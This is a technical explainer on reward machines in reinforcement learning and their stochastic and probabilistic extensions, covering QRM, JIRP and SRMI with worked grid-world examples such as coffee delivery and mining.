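# Stochastic, counting, symbolic and hierarchical extensions of reward machines

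## What a reward machine is and where it falls short

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and learns by trial and error to collect more reward over time. A reward machine expresses the rule that produces those numbers as a finite automaton, a device with a finite set of internal states and rules for moving between them. It reads high-level events in the environment, such as "the agent has reached the coffee machine", and outputs the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first proposed the idea at a conference in 2018, and their *Reward Machines* (2020) is the standard account. They observed that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. An agent that can use the structure needs fewer interactions to learn a task, and a person can read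 the automaton as a diagram of the task.

### Rewards that depend on history

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is a set of states, A a set of actions, p(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) the reward for that transition. The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, and the agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

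Ordinary tasks can violate the restriction. The standard example in this literature is an office drawn as a grid of 12 × 9 cells, where the state is the agent's cell and the actions are moves in four directions. The agent must fetch coffee and then go to the office, for a reward of 1 on completion and 0 at every other step. Stepping onto the office cell should therefore earn 1 only if the agent has already picked up coffee, so the reward can't be determined from the cell alone.

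A reward machine takes sets of propositions as input, rather than coordinates. The designer chooses a finite set P of propositions, such as "coffee" and "office", and supplies a labelling function L : S × A × S → 2^P, which maps each environment transition to the set of propositions true in it (2^P is the set of all subsets of P). *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid in which moving left from cell (4, 6) to cell (3, 6) produces the label {coffee}. Most moves produce the empty label {}.

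### The definition, and one task traced by hand

A reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δ, ρ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ the initial one, and F a set of terminal states that end the task. The transition function δ : U × 2^P → U ∪ F takes the current machine state and the label and returns the next machine state. The last component, ρ, comes in two forms:

- In a *simple* reward machine, ρ : U × 2^P → ℝ returns a number for each machine state and label.
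- In a *general* reward machine, ρ : U → [S × A × S → ℝ] returns, for each machine state, a whole reward function over environment transitions.

The general form matters when the reward depends on something that no proposition captures. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah-like robot to run laps between two points. It received a reward of 1000 for each lap and a small penalty at every step that grew with the square of the forces on its joints. A finite set of labels can't represent the exact forces, so that task needs a general machine. Every simple machine is also a general one, because the reward function for state u can label the transition and look up the number.

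Coffee delivery needs only a simple machine with two non-terminal states, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (coffee in hand), and one terminal state t. The transition from u₀ to u₁ has the guard "coffee", the condition that must hold for the machine to take it. The transition from u₁ to t has the guard "office" and pays 1. Any other label leaves the machine where it is and pays 0. Suppose the agent starts in cell (4, 6), as in the example of Parac and colleagues, and makes four moves:

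| Move | New cell | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | (3, 6) | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | {} | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | {} | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | {office} | u₁ → t | 1 |

If the agent had gone straight down from its starting cell, it would have made the same last move, from (4, 5) to (4, 4) with the label {office}, but the machine would still have been in u₀ and the reward would have been 0.

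The two runs end with the same environment transition and differ only in the machine state, which holds all the history that affects the reward. The agent can therefore solve the problem by choosing its action based on the pair ⟨s, u⟩. Action a leads to environment state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and u and the label L(s, a, s′) then determine the next machine state, u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and the reward. Because nothing earlier affects the next pair or the reward, the pairs form a Markov decision process, called the product process. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected return in it as in the original task. Any standard learning algorithm can run on the product process unchanged, though in the office grid it must handle 216 pairs instead of 108 cells.

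### Q-learning for reward machines

Running a standard algorithm on the product process makes no use of the fact that the agent has the machine. Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) does. Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, u, a) of the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in ⟨s, u⟩ and acts as well as possible afterwards, and after each step it moves one such estimate towards what has just happened. After a step from s to s′, QRM performs the following update for *every* non-terminal machine state u, whichever one the machine was really in:

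Q(s, u, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, u′, a′) ]

Here α is the learning rate, u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and r is the reward the machine would have output from u. If u′ is terminal, the term with γ is zero.

Take the agent that walks to the office without coffee, with all estimates at zero and α = 0.5. For the real machine state, u₀, the move from (4, 5) to (4, 4) earns nothing and the estimate stays at zero. For u₁ the same move would have ended the task with a reward of 1, so Q((4, 5), u₁, down) rises to 0.5. The agent now has a first estimate of how to deliver coffee, before it has ever found any. These additional updates are counterfactual updates, and they are sound because the machine state has no influence on how the environment moves: s′ would have come up with the same probability from any u. For the same reason the convergence proof for tabular Q-learning carries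 over, and QRM reaches an optimal policy in the limit if the agent keeps visiting every state and action. (QRM as first published stores a separate Q-function for each machine state. A later variant, counterfactual experiences for reward machines, stores a single one. With tables the two behave identically.)

Each environment step requires |U| updates instead of one. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that a single office task took 11.9 seconds with counterfactual updates and 2.5 seconds without. Ten tasks learned together in a Minecraft-like grid took 49.2 minutes with them and 1.3 minutes without, since the updates covered the machine states of all ten tasks. With neural networks in place of tables, the difference can nearly vanish (3.4 hours against 3.1 for a single task in a world of moving balls), in part because a graphics processor handles the updates in parallel.

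How much the counterfactual updates help depends on the task. In the lap task, the cheetah robot trained with them completed about nine laps per episode by the end of training, while the baseline without them was still no better than random after 30 million steps. In a second cheetah task, a chain of six machine states with a large reward only at the far end, the updates helped unreliably because imagining the robot in another machine state seldom produced a reward. A hierarchical method, which learns one sub-policy for each transition of the machine, did better on this task. It can settle on a suboptimal policy, though, because each sub-policy learns to reach its own subgoal quickly without accounting for what comes next.

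### Learning the machine as well

QRM requires the reward machine in advance. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement with an algorithm called JIRP. The agent still has the labelling function and observes its rewards, but it has to infer the machine that links labels to rewards.

JIRP keeps a hypothesis machine and runs QRM episodes with it. Each episode produces a trace, which consists of the sequence of labels and the sequence of rewards. If the hypothesis machine outputs the observed rewards when it reads the observed labels, learning continues. If its outputs differ from the observed rewards, the trace is a counterexample. The algorithm stores it and looks for a new machine that fits all stored traces with as few states as possible. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it writes a propositional formula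 that can be made true exactly when some machine with k states fits the traces. It passes each formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values that make a formula true. The first k that succeeds gives the smallest machine, and the truth values encode its transitions and rewards.

If the first hypothesis for the coffee task is a machine that always gives reward 0, the trace in the table above contradicts it. The smallest machine that fits this trace has one state and gives reward 1 for {office}. With that hypothesis the agent soon walks straight to the office and gets reward 0, which is a second counterexample. A one-state machine cannot give both rewards for the same label, so k goes up to 2. The correct machine now fits, but so does a two-state machine that switches state at every empty label, since two empty labels came before the office in the first trace and one in the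 second. The solver may well return the wrong one, and ruling it out takes further traces.

This process ends because it always chooses the *smallest* machine that fits the stored traces. The true machine fits every trace, so no hypothesis has more states than the true one, and there are only finitely many machines up to that size. No discarded hypothesis returns, because a stored trace contradicts it. The guarantee is rather theoretical, though. Xu and colleagues prove convergence for episodes of at least 2^(|M|+1) · (|A|+1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of machine states. For 108 cells and two machine states, that is about 2 × 10³³ steps, while their office experiments used episodes of 1000. Deciding whether a consistent machine with k states exists is also NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

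For the experiments, Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the SAT solver with a polynomial-time heuristic, which builds a tree from the traces and merges states wherever the result still fits the traces. The convergence proof no longer applies, but JIRP still found optimal policies in the office world within 150,000 training steps, while two baselines without a machine reached 60% of the optimal reward after 200,000. In a driving task, the machine it learned had a different structure from the true one but agreed with it on every label sequence the environment can produce. A correct learned machine can thus look different from the one a designer would draw, which somewhat weakens the argument that reward machines are legible.

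### What a finite automaton can express

We can compare reward machines with their extensions by treating each label as a letter, each run as a word, and the set of runs that deserve the reward as a language. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts languages into classes by the grammars that generate them, and each class corresponds to the memory a device needs to recognise its languages.

| Class of language | Memory needed | Example task |
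|---|---|---|
| Regular | a finite set of states | fetch coffee, then go to the office |
| Deterministic context-free | a finite set of states and one stack, with never more than one possible move | observe A some number N of times, then B, then C exactly N times |
| Context-sensitive | working memory proportional to the length of the word | collect all the mail, make one coffee per item, deliver both |
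| Recursively enumerable | unlimited memory, as in a Turing machine | spell out a computer program that eventually halts |

The second and third tasks come from *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023). In the mail task, the amount of mail varies from episode to episode, and the agent fails if the number of coffees is wrong. One stack is enough to check the coffees against the mail, but the check uses up the stack's contents and leaves nothing to compare the deliveries with. The fourth task is a standard textbook example. A device can run the program and confirm that it halts, but if the program never halts, the device never produces an answer.

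Reward machines cover only the first row. To see why they cannot cover the second, suppose that a machine with m states correctly rewards A repeated N times, then B, then C repeated N times, for every N. There are m + 1 possible counts of A from 0 to m but only m states, so the machine must be in the same state after i occurrences of A as after some larger number j. From then on, it treats the two runs identically. If it gives reward for i occurrences of A followed by B and i of C, it also gives reward for j occurrences of A followed by B and i of C, which is wrong. Adding states can make the machine correct for larger values of N, but not for every N.

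The argument no longer applies if N has an upper limit, because an ordinary machine can then use one state for each count. Real training episodes have finite length, so in practice extra memory is useful mainly because it keeps the machine small. Bester and colleagues needed special programs to generate the ordinary reward machines for their mail task, and they describe these machines as hard to specify and verify.

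### Four limits

A simple reward machine assigns exactly one reward to each pair of machine state and label. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, give the example of a coffee machine that malfunctions 10% of the time and produces coffee that earns no reward. The same labels then earn a reward of 1 on most runs and 0 on the others. Once JIRP has stored two traces with equal labels and unequal rewards, its search over k never succeeds, because no machine of any size fits both traces. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, call the assumption of noise-free rewards overly idealised. Stochastic reward machines randomise the reward, while probabilistic reward machines randomise the transition.

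The counting argument shows that reward machines are limited by their finite memory. Counting reward automata add counters, and *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack. Other variants track numeric quantities, registers or clocks.

The labels are another weak point, because somebody has to build a detector for every proposition and the theory assumes that the detectors never err. Toro Icarte and colleagues listed noisy detectors, and learning the labelling function together with the machine, among their open problems. Parac and colleagues have since made progress on noise with Prob-IRM, which maintains a probability for each machine state instead of a single current state. Under noisy labels, it performed about as well as baselines with handcrafted machines, but a person still has to choose the propositions. Symbolic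 reward machines, the subject of *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), use logical formulas as guards.

Finally, even regular tasks can require very large machines. A machine for "bring coffee and mail to the office, collected in either order" has four non-terminal states, one for each combination of items already collected. With n items in any order, it needs 2ⁿ such states, so ten items require 1,024. Each state enlarges the product process, adds an update to each QRM step, and lengthens the search for a consistent machine. A diagram with a thousand nodes is also hard to read. Hierarchies of reward machines, in which machines can call one another, address this problem most directly.

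The benefit of an extension is therefore that it expresses reward functions that a plain machine cannot express, or can express only by becoming very large. This benefit has to outweigh the changes needed to make QRM or JIRP work with the extension, the added computation, and the loss of legibility. The computation can grow quickly because counterfactual updates run over every configuration, meaning the machine state together with any extra memory. The coffee machine has two non-terminal configurations, and with a single counter it would have two for each value the counter can take.

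## Stochastic reward machines, whose rewards are drawn from a distribution

The simplest way to allow different rewards for the same labels is to have the automaton output a probability distribution instead of a number. Corazza and colleagues introduced this model, the stochastic reward machine, at AAAI 2022 and published an extended version in 2025. Parac and colleagues classify work on uncertain reward machines by whether the rewards, the transitions or the labels are uncertain. In a stochastic reward machine, only the rewards are uncertain. The agent detects every event correctly, and the labels determine the machine state as they do in an ordinary reward machine.

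### The definition, and a mining task traced by hand

A stochastic reward machine ⟨U, u₀, F, δ, ρ⟩ differs from a simple reward machine only in its output function ρ : U × 2^P → O, where O is a finite set of probability distributions over rewards. When the machine reads a label ℓ in state u, it moves to δ(u, ℓ) and outputs a reward sampled from ρ(u, ℓ). Corazza and colleagues focus on distributions whose values lie within a bounded interval [a, b]. A distribution with a = b always gives the same reward, so every simple reward machine is also a stochastic one.

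The running example, Mining, is a grid world in which the agent must find equipment, collect platinum or gold, and then sell the ore at a marketplace. The ore's purity and the market price vary, and the agent can't influence either. The machine has four non-terminal states: u₀ at the start, u₁ once the agent has equipment, u₂ once it has equipment and platinum, and u₃ once it has equipment and gold. A sale leads to the terminal state t and gives a reward drawn uniformly from between 0.8 and 1.2 for platinum, or between 0.9 and 1.3 for gold. Stepping into a trap also leads to t. All transitions other than sales give a reward of 0.

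| Step | Label | Machine state | Output distribution | Sampled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {} | u₀ | always 0 | 0 |
| 2 | {equipment} | u₀ → u₁ | always 0 | 0 |
| 3 | {} | u₁ | always 0 | 0 |
| 4 | {platinum} | u₁ → u₂ | always 0 | 0 |
| 5 | {} | u₂ | always 0 | 0 |
| 6 | {} | u₂ | always 0 | 0 |
| 7 | {marketplace} | u₂ → t | uniform on [0.8, 1.2] | 0.95 |

Another run with the same seven labels would pass through the same machine states and might end with a reward of 1.08. (A sentence in both versions of the paper gives the average prices the wrong way round, as 1.1 for platinum and 1 for gold. The diagram of the machine and the sample trace both have 1 for platinum.)

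Q-learning for reward machines needs only one change. The counterfactual update for each machine state u samples its reward from ρ(u, ℓ) instead of using a fixed number. Ordinary Q-learning converges with random rewards as long as their distribution depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The product process meets this condition, so the convergence guarantee still holds.

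### Only the means affect the optimal policy

Corazza and colleagues call two stochastic reward machines *equivalent in expectation* if their output distributions have the same mean at every position in every label sequence. The distributions may otherwise differ. Their first lemma is that two such machines induce the same optimal policy in any environment.

The reason is visible in the equation for the value of a policy π in the product process. With ℓ = L(s, a, s′) and u′ = δ(u, ℓ), the value of taking action a in ⟨s, u⟩ is

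Q(s, u, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ E[ρ(u, ℓ)] + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′, u′) Q(s′, u′, a′) ]

The reward distribution affects the expected return only through its mean, E[ρ(u, ℓ)]. The sampled value has no effect on s′ or u′, so nothing later depends on it. If the two machines have different structures, replacing every distribution with its mean leaves two ordinary reward machines that output the same rewards for every label sequence, and so reward the same behaviour.

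An agent that maximises expected return therefore gains nothing from the distributions if it already has the machine. A designer who knows that platinum sells for 1 on average can write 1 on the transition and use an ordinary reward machine. Learning would even be steadier. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimated value of a platinum sale keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.026 if the updates use sampled prices, and it settles at exactly 1 if they use the mean. (An agent that also cared about risk would need the whole distribution, but the lemma does not cover such agents.)

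The model offers a way to infer an unknown machine from noisy rewards. Corazza and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm could also output an ordinary machine with mean rewards. They keep the distributions because these give readers information about the noise, and because the model then corresponds directly to the reward function it describes.

### How noise breaks JIRP

JIRP accepts only exact matches between predicted and observed rewards. When prices vary continuously, the chance that the next price equals any particular number is zero, so every sale is a counterexample to any hypothesis machine.

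If two sales at different prices have identical label sequences, no machine fits both, as with the faulty coffee machine. If the label sequences differ, perhaps because the agent took an extra step, a consistent machine may exist, but it will be far too large. Each machine state can give only one reward for {marketplace}, so a hundred sales at a hundred different prices require at least a hundred machine states, although the task needs only four non-terminal ones. Each further sale can add another state and lengthen the search.

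Corazza and colleagues built a baseline that averages out the noise. Whenever the agent meets a counterexample, it pauses learning and replays the same trajectory until it has enough samples. It then replaces the rewards with estimated means, merges estimates that probably belong to the same mean, and passes the cleaned traces to JIRP's inference method. In Mining, the average of 20 platinum prices has a standard error of about 0.026, which is small compared with the 0.1 gap between platinum and gold.

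The drawback is that the agent must reproduce whole trajectories on demand. It can't replay just a single transition, because it doesn't yet know which machine state it was in. When actions have random outcomes, repeating the same actions may not produce the same trajectory.

### Stochastic Reward Machine Inference

Stochastic Reward Machine Inference (SRMI) needs no replays. (In the accompanying code, *Stochastic Reward Machines*, it has the name S-JIRP.) It replaces JIRP's exact comparison with a tolerance. The agent receives a noise bound ε, which is half the width of the widest reward distribution. A hypothesis machine is consistent with a trace if every observed reward rᵢ lies within ε of the mean of the distribution dᵢ that the machine outputs at that step:

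|rᵢ − E[dᵢ]| ≤ ε

The widest distributions in Mining span 0.4, so ε is 0.2 there. Corazza and colleagues suggest that in practice the bound might come from a sensor's specified error tolerance.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary hypothesis machine and repeats four steps:

1. Run a QRM episode with the hypothesis machine and add the trace to an archive A of all traces so far.
2. If the trace is inconsistent with the hypothesis machine, add it to the set X of counterexamples and try to repair the machine by changing its mean rewards, without touching its states or transitions.
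3. If no choice of means works, search for the smallest machine that is consistent with all of X.
4. After a repair or a new search, re-estimate the means from the archive and reset the Q-values.

The paper calls a counterexample "Type 1" if new means can resolve it and "Type 2" if it requires a new structure. The two are easy to tell apart in principle, because a fixed structure assigns each stored reward to one transition, and suitable means exist exactly when the rewards on each transition differ by at most 2ε.

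#### The constraint problem

For the search in step 3, SRMI writes a formula for each machine size in turn, as JIRP does, but with three sorts of variable. The true-or-false variable d(u, ℓ, u′) encodes that label ℓ takes the machine from u to u′. The true-or-false variable x(λ, u) encodes that the machine is in state u after reading the label sequence λ. The real number o(u, ℓ) is the mean reward for reading ℓ in u. Four constraints tie them together:

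- Before any label, the machine is in u₀ and in no other state.
- For each u and ℓ, exactly one d(u, ℓ, u′) is true.
- If x(λ, u) and d(u, ℓ, u′) are true, then x(λℓ, u′) is true, for every sequence λℓ that begins a stored trace.
- If x(λ, u) is true and some stored trace has reward r for the label ℓ that follows λ, then |o(u, ℓ) − r| ≤ ε.

The last constraint contains real numbers, so a plain SAT solver cannot handle the formula. Corazza and colleagues used Z3, a solver that combines propositional logic with arithmetic. Setting ε to 0 reduces the constraint to JIRP's exact match, so the problem is at least as hard as JIRP's. The formula grows quickly with the number of propositions. Mining has five propositions, which give 32 possible labels. A machine with five states then needs 800 transition variables and 160 means, plus one variable for each pair of machine state and stored prefix.

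Suppose ε is 0.1 and X contains two traces with the same labels but final rewards of 0.95 and 1.05. Both traces end on the same transition in any machine. That transition's mean must lie between 0.85 and 1.05 to fit the first reward, and between 0.95 and 1.15 to fit the second. A mean between 0.95 and 1.05 fits both, whereas JIRP would have found no machine for these traces.

Suppose the hypothesis machine has a mean of 1.00 and another run with these labels gives a reward of 1.12. The new trace is a counterexample because 1.12 is 0.12 away from the mean, but SRMI can repair the machine by choosing any mean between 1.02 and 1.05, which fits all three rewards. Now suppose a run with different labels reaches the same transition of the hypothesis machine and receives 1.20. This reward is 0.25 above the lowest one, and a single transition can only cover a range of 0.2. The two label sequences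 must therefore lead to different machine states before the final label, so SRMI has to search for a new structure.

#### Estimating the means

The solver may return any means that satisfy the constraints, even ones far from the true means. Corazza and colleagues give the example of a one-state machine whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 for one label and between 10 and 100 for another. The wider interval makes ε equal to 45, so any mean from −44 to 45 is consistent with the rewards in the narrower one.

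Step 4 corrects this. SRMI runs the new hypothesis machine on every archived trace consistent with it and collects the rewards observed on each transition. It then sets each mean to the midrange, which is halfway between the smallest and largest rewards. For rewards of 0.95, 1.05 and 1.12, the midrange is 1.035. An ordinary average could fail the consistency test. For example, one reward of 0.95 and nine of 1.12 average about 1.10, which is more than 0.1 from 0.95.

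The midrange is a sound estimate of the mean only for symmetric distributions. For asymmetric ones, the extended algorithm keeps two machines with the same structure. It tests consistency with one and runs Q-learning with the other, whose outputs are centred on ordinary averages.

SRMI gives every output the same width of 2ε. In Mining, it would assign the equipment transition a uniform distribution from −0.2 to 0.2, although that transition always gives a reward of 0. The learned machine therefore shows the average rewards and the order of the subtasks, but not how noisy each reward is. The claim that explicit distributions improve legibility is more convincing for machines written by hand than for those inferred by SRMI.

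#### Resetting the Q-values

The published SRMI algorithm resets all Q-values at every new hypothesis, even when a repair has only moved one mean from 1.00 to 1.035. Xu and colleagues reduced the same waste in a faster version of JIRP, which collects counterexamples and infers a new machine only once every N episodes. It also copies the Q-values of an old machine state to a new one if the two would output the same rewards for every future label sequence. Both changes preserve JIRP's convergence guarantee. The copying rule would seldom apply in SRMI, though, because changing the mean on one transition changes the future rewards of every machine state that can reach it. SRMI would need an approximate version of the rule.

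### When the algorithm converges

A tolerance of ε cannot separate two reward distributions if a single interval of width 2ε covers both. Corazza and colleagues therefore assume that any two output distributions that fit inside such an interval have the same mean. They illustrate this with two pairs of uniform distributions, both with ε = 0.5:

- Distributions on [0.1, 0.2] and [0, 1] violate the assumption. The interval [0, 1] covers both, but their means are 0.15 and 0.5, so the agent would need to tell them apart.
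- Distributions on [0.1, 0.9] and [0, 1] satisfy it. The same interval covers both, but each has a mean of 0.5, so confusing them does no harm.

Mining also satisfies the assumption. The platinum and gold prices together span 0.8 to 1.3, a width of 0.5, which exceeds 2ε = 0.4. Two distributions that both have the maximum width 2ε fit within one interval of that width only if they cover the same interval. The assumption is violated when a narrow distribution, or a fixed reward, lies close to a wide one.

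Separation can be slow even when the assumption holds. A hypothesis machine that treats platinum and gold alike remains repairable until the agent sees a gold price more than 0.4 above a platinum price. If we pick one sale of each at random, the chance of such a difference is 1 in 32. Such pairs become rarer as the two means get closer.

Under this assumption, and if the agent keeps taking occasional random actions, SRMI converges in the limit to a machine equivalent in expectation to the true one. The proof first applies the argument for JIRP to structures instead of whole machines. Once no choice of means makes a structure fit the stored counterexamples, SRMI never proposes that structure again, so the structure eventually stops changing. After that, all rewards collected on a given transition come from distributions with equal means, and the midrange approaches that mean as more extreme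 samples arrive.

Convergence to an optimal policy then follows from the lemma on equivalence in expectation and the convergence of QRM. The theorem requires the same impractically long episodes as the one for JIRP. The agent also has to discard its Q-values repeatedly, because repairable counterexamples never stop entirely. But these counterexamples become rarer as the estimates improve, so the agent has longer and longer periods in which to learn.

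### Experiments in Mining and Harvest

Corazza and colleagues compared SRMI with JIRP and the replay baseline in two environments. They ran each algorithm ten times per environment and plotted the median of the total reward per episode, averaged over the last 100 episodes.

In Mining, the baseline replayed 20 trajectories for each counterexample. SRMI converged to an optimal policy, with a reward of about 1, in fewer steps than the baseline. JIRP timed out while trying to infer larger and larger machines.

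A reward of 1 is the average price of platinum, and gold sells for 0.1 more. On the simplified map in the paper, the route via gold is two steps longer, so platinum would be the better choice with a discount factor below about 0.95. An agent whose hypothesis machine treated the two ores alike would also choose platinum, because its route is shorter. The reward curve is therefore good evidence that SRMI learned the order of the subtasks, but weaker evidence that it learned to distinguish the two prices.

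The second environment, Harvest, models a farming cycle. The agent must plant, water, harvest and sell in that order, while the environment moves at random between a good, a medium and a bad state. The average reward for a sale depends on the environment's state at harvest. The machine has six states, and its diagram shows a reward between 1.6 and 2.4 for one kind of sale and a penalty between 0.8 and 1.2 for breaking the cycle. The labelling function returns the whole environment transition rather than hand-chosen propositions, so each trajectory is its own label sequence.

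With this design, the baseline got stuck trying to collect even the five samples it needed per counterexample. The most likely outcome of any step has a probability of 0.8, so even the most likely path of 20 steps comes up only about once in 87 attempts. JIRP timed out again, and SRMI learned the optimal policy. Harvest was chosen to expose the need for replays, so the result shows that the baseline can fail completely, but not how often it would fail on other tasks.

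All three algorithms did equally well in versions of both environments with fixed rewards. Corazza and colleagues conclude that SRMI adds no runtime when there is no noise. However, their curves count environment steps, so they show that SRMI needs no additional experience but don't measure how long the solver takes.

The extended version adds a comparison of SRMI with two neural-network methods. One was a double deep Q-network that received the last 200 labels as input. The other was a hierarchical method that had access to the structure of the true machine, which SRMI had to infer. SRMI clearly outperformed both.

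### Wrong noise bounds and unbounded noise

The experiments do not test a wrong ε, but its consequences are fairly easy to work out from the constraints. Suppose the agent in Mining sets ε to 0.1 instead of 0.2. Eventually it sells platinum at 0.85 and at 1.15 after identical labels. These prices are 0.3 apart, but a transition can cover a range of only 0.2, so no machine fits and the search never ends, as in JIRP.

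A value of ε that is too large has the opposite effect. At ε = 0.25, an interval can cover all platinum and gold prices, so a machine that never distinguishes the two ores remains consistent with every trace. At ε = 0.65, an interval can also cover the reward of 0 for reaching the marketplace empty-handed. A machine with a single state is then consistent with every possible trace, so the search for the smallest machine never adds a state for the equipment or the ore.

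The agent could estimate ε by replaying a trajectory and measuring the spread of its rewards. But with continuous noise, the observed spread is almost always smaller than the true one, so the estimate would need a safety margin. In Mining, that margin must stay below 0.05 because ε must lie between 0.2 and 0.25.

If the noise is unbounded, no value of ε is safe, because an agent that keeps exploring will eventually see rewards too far apart for one transition to cover. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and ε is three standard deviations, so that one transition can cover a range of six. Only about 0.3% of rewards lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, but the expected gap between the largest and smallest of 500 samples is already about six. SRMI can't ignore extreme rewards as outliers, because it requires the machine to be consistent with every stored counterexample.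 Some restriction on the noise is unavoidable in any case. Corazza and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Everitt and co-workers that learning is impossible if the rewards can be corrupted arbitrarily.

Even the correct ε does not help when the noise is as large as the reward itself. In the faulty coffee machine described by Yu and colleagues, a delivery gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The rewards span the interval [0, 1], so ε is 0.5. The same interval covers the fixed reward of 0 for arriving at the office without coffee, although the two means are 0.9 and 0, and this violates the assumption behind the convergence theorem. A one-state machine that outputs 0.5 on average for {office} is consistent with every trace the agent can produce, but it has no state to record whether the agent is carrying coffee. The randomness here determines whether the delivery counts at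 all, and probabilistic reward machines represent that kind of randomness in their transitions.

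## Probabilistic reward machines, whose transitions are random

In a stochastic reward machine, two runs with the same labels always reach the same machine state, and chance affects only the size of the rewards. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, Topper and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022) makes the transitions random instead, so that one label can lead to several machine states. Many ordinary events behave this way. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a key that needs several turns to open a door and a card that works only after several swipes.

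### The definition, and the faulty coffee machine traced by hand

A probabilistic reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, Γ, τ, ρ⟩. As before, U, u₀ and F are the machine states, the initial state and the terminal states. Γ is a finite set of numerical rewards. When the machine reads a label ℓ in state u, it moves to state u′ with probability τ(u, ℓ, u′) and outputs the reward ρ(u, ℓ, u′) from Γ. The reward can therefore depend on the next state as well as on u and ℓ. If every probability is 0 or 1, the machine is a simple reward machine.

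Dohmen and colleagues illustrate the definition with the faulty coffee machine. In 10% of cases it makes weak coffee, which the office rejects. The label {coffee} takes the machine from u₀ to u₁ (good coffee) with probability 0.9 and to u₂ (weak coffee) with probability 0.1. The same four labels can then produce two different runs:

| Label | Run with good coffee (90%) | Reward | Run with weak coffee (10%) | Reward |
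|---|---|---|---|---|
| {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 | u₀ → u₂ | 0 |
| {} | u₁ | 0 | u₂ | 0 |
| {} | u₁ | 0 | u₂ | 0 |
| {office} | u₁ → t | 1 | u₂ → t | 0 |

Q-learning for reward machines needs only a small change if the agent knows the machine. Each counterfactual update averages over the possible next machine states, where ℓ = L(s, a, s′):

Q(s, u, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, u, a) + α Σᵤ′ τ(u, ℓ, u′) [ ρ(u, ℓ, u′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, u′, a′) ]

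If carrying good coffee is worth 0.8 and carrying weak coffee is worth nothing, the move onto the coffee cell is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 before discounting. The updates remain sound because the machine state still does not affect the environment's transitions.

### How random transitions differ from random rewards

A stochastic reward machine with two non-terminal states could also describe this task. It would move from u₀ to u₁ on {coffee}, then on {office} output a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. For any sequence of labels, it assigns each reward sequence the same probability as the machine with three non-terminal states does.

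The two models differ when one random event affects several rewards. Suppose the agent takes a pot of coffee to two offices, and each gives a reward of 1 if the coffee is good, which has probability 0.9. In the stochastic machine, the two rewards are independent because the labels alone determine the machine state. The agent is rewarded at both offices with probability 0.81 and at exactly one with probability 0.18. In the probabilistic machine, it is rewarded at both with probability 0.9 and at neither with probability 0.1. The average total is 1.8 in each case, but the best behaviour can differ. After a rejection at the first office, the agent in the probabilistic model knows that the coffee is bad and should fetch another pot if it can. In the stochastic model, the second office would still give a reward with probability 0.9.

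This is why Corazza and colleagues' lemma that only mean rewards affect the optimal policy has no counterpart for probabilistic reward machines. Replacing the random transition with an average would remove information the agent can act on.

A probabilistic machine can simulate any stochastic one with finitely many reward values by using a separate next state for each value. It can't represent the continuous prices of the Mining task, because Γ is finite. Later definitions remove this restriction. Bourel and colleagues, for example, let both the transitions and the rewards be random.

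A designer could also keep an ordinary reward machine and move the randomness into the environment. The environment would then determine whether each cup is weak and give weak cups their own label. Dohmen and colleagues report that emulating a probabilistic machine this way requires an exponential increase in size.

### Whether the agent knows the machine state

An agent that knows an ordinary reward machine and reads the labels can always work out the current machine state, but this isn't always possible with a probabilistic one. After {coffee}, an agent that sees only labels and rewards knows that the machine is in u₁ with probability 0.9 and in u₂ with probability 0.1. It learns nothing more about the state until it reaches the office.

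This uncertainty can lower the reward the agent is able to earn. Suppose another visit to the coffee machine replaced the cup. An agent that could see the reward machine's state u would go back until it had good coffee, and without discounting it would earn 1 in every episode. An agent that couldn't see u would earn 0.9 on average however many times it went back. The pair ⟨s, u⟩ still defines a product process, but the second agent observes only part of it and must choose actions based on its beliefs about u.

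Dohmen and colleagues use a property called *reward-determinism* to avoid the problem. A machine has this property if, whenever a label can lead from one machine state to two different ones, the two transitions give different rewards. The agent can then identify the new machine state from the reward it just received. The coffee machine in the table lacks the property, since both transitions on {coffee} give a reward of 0.

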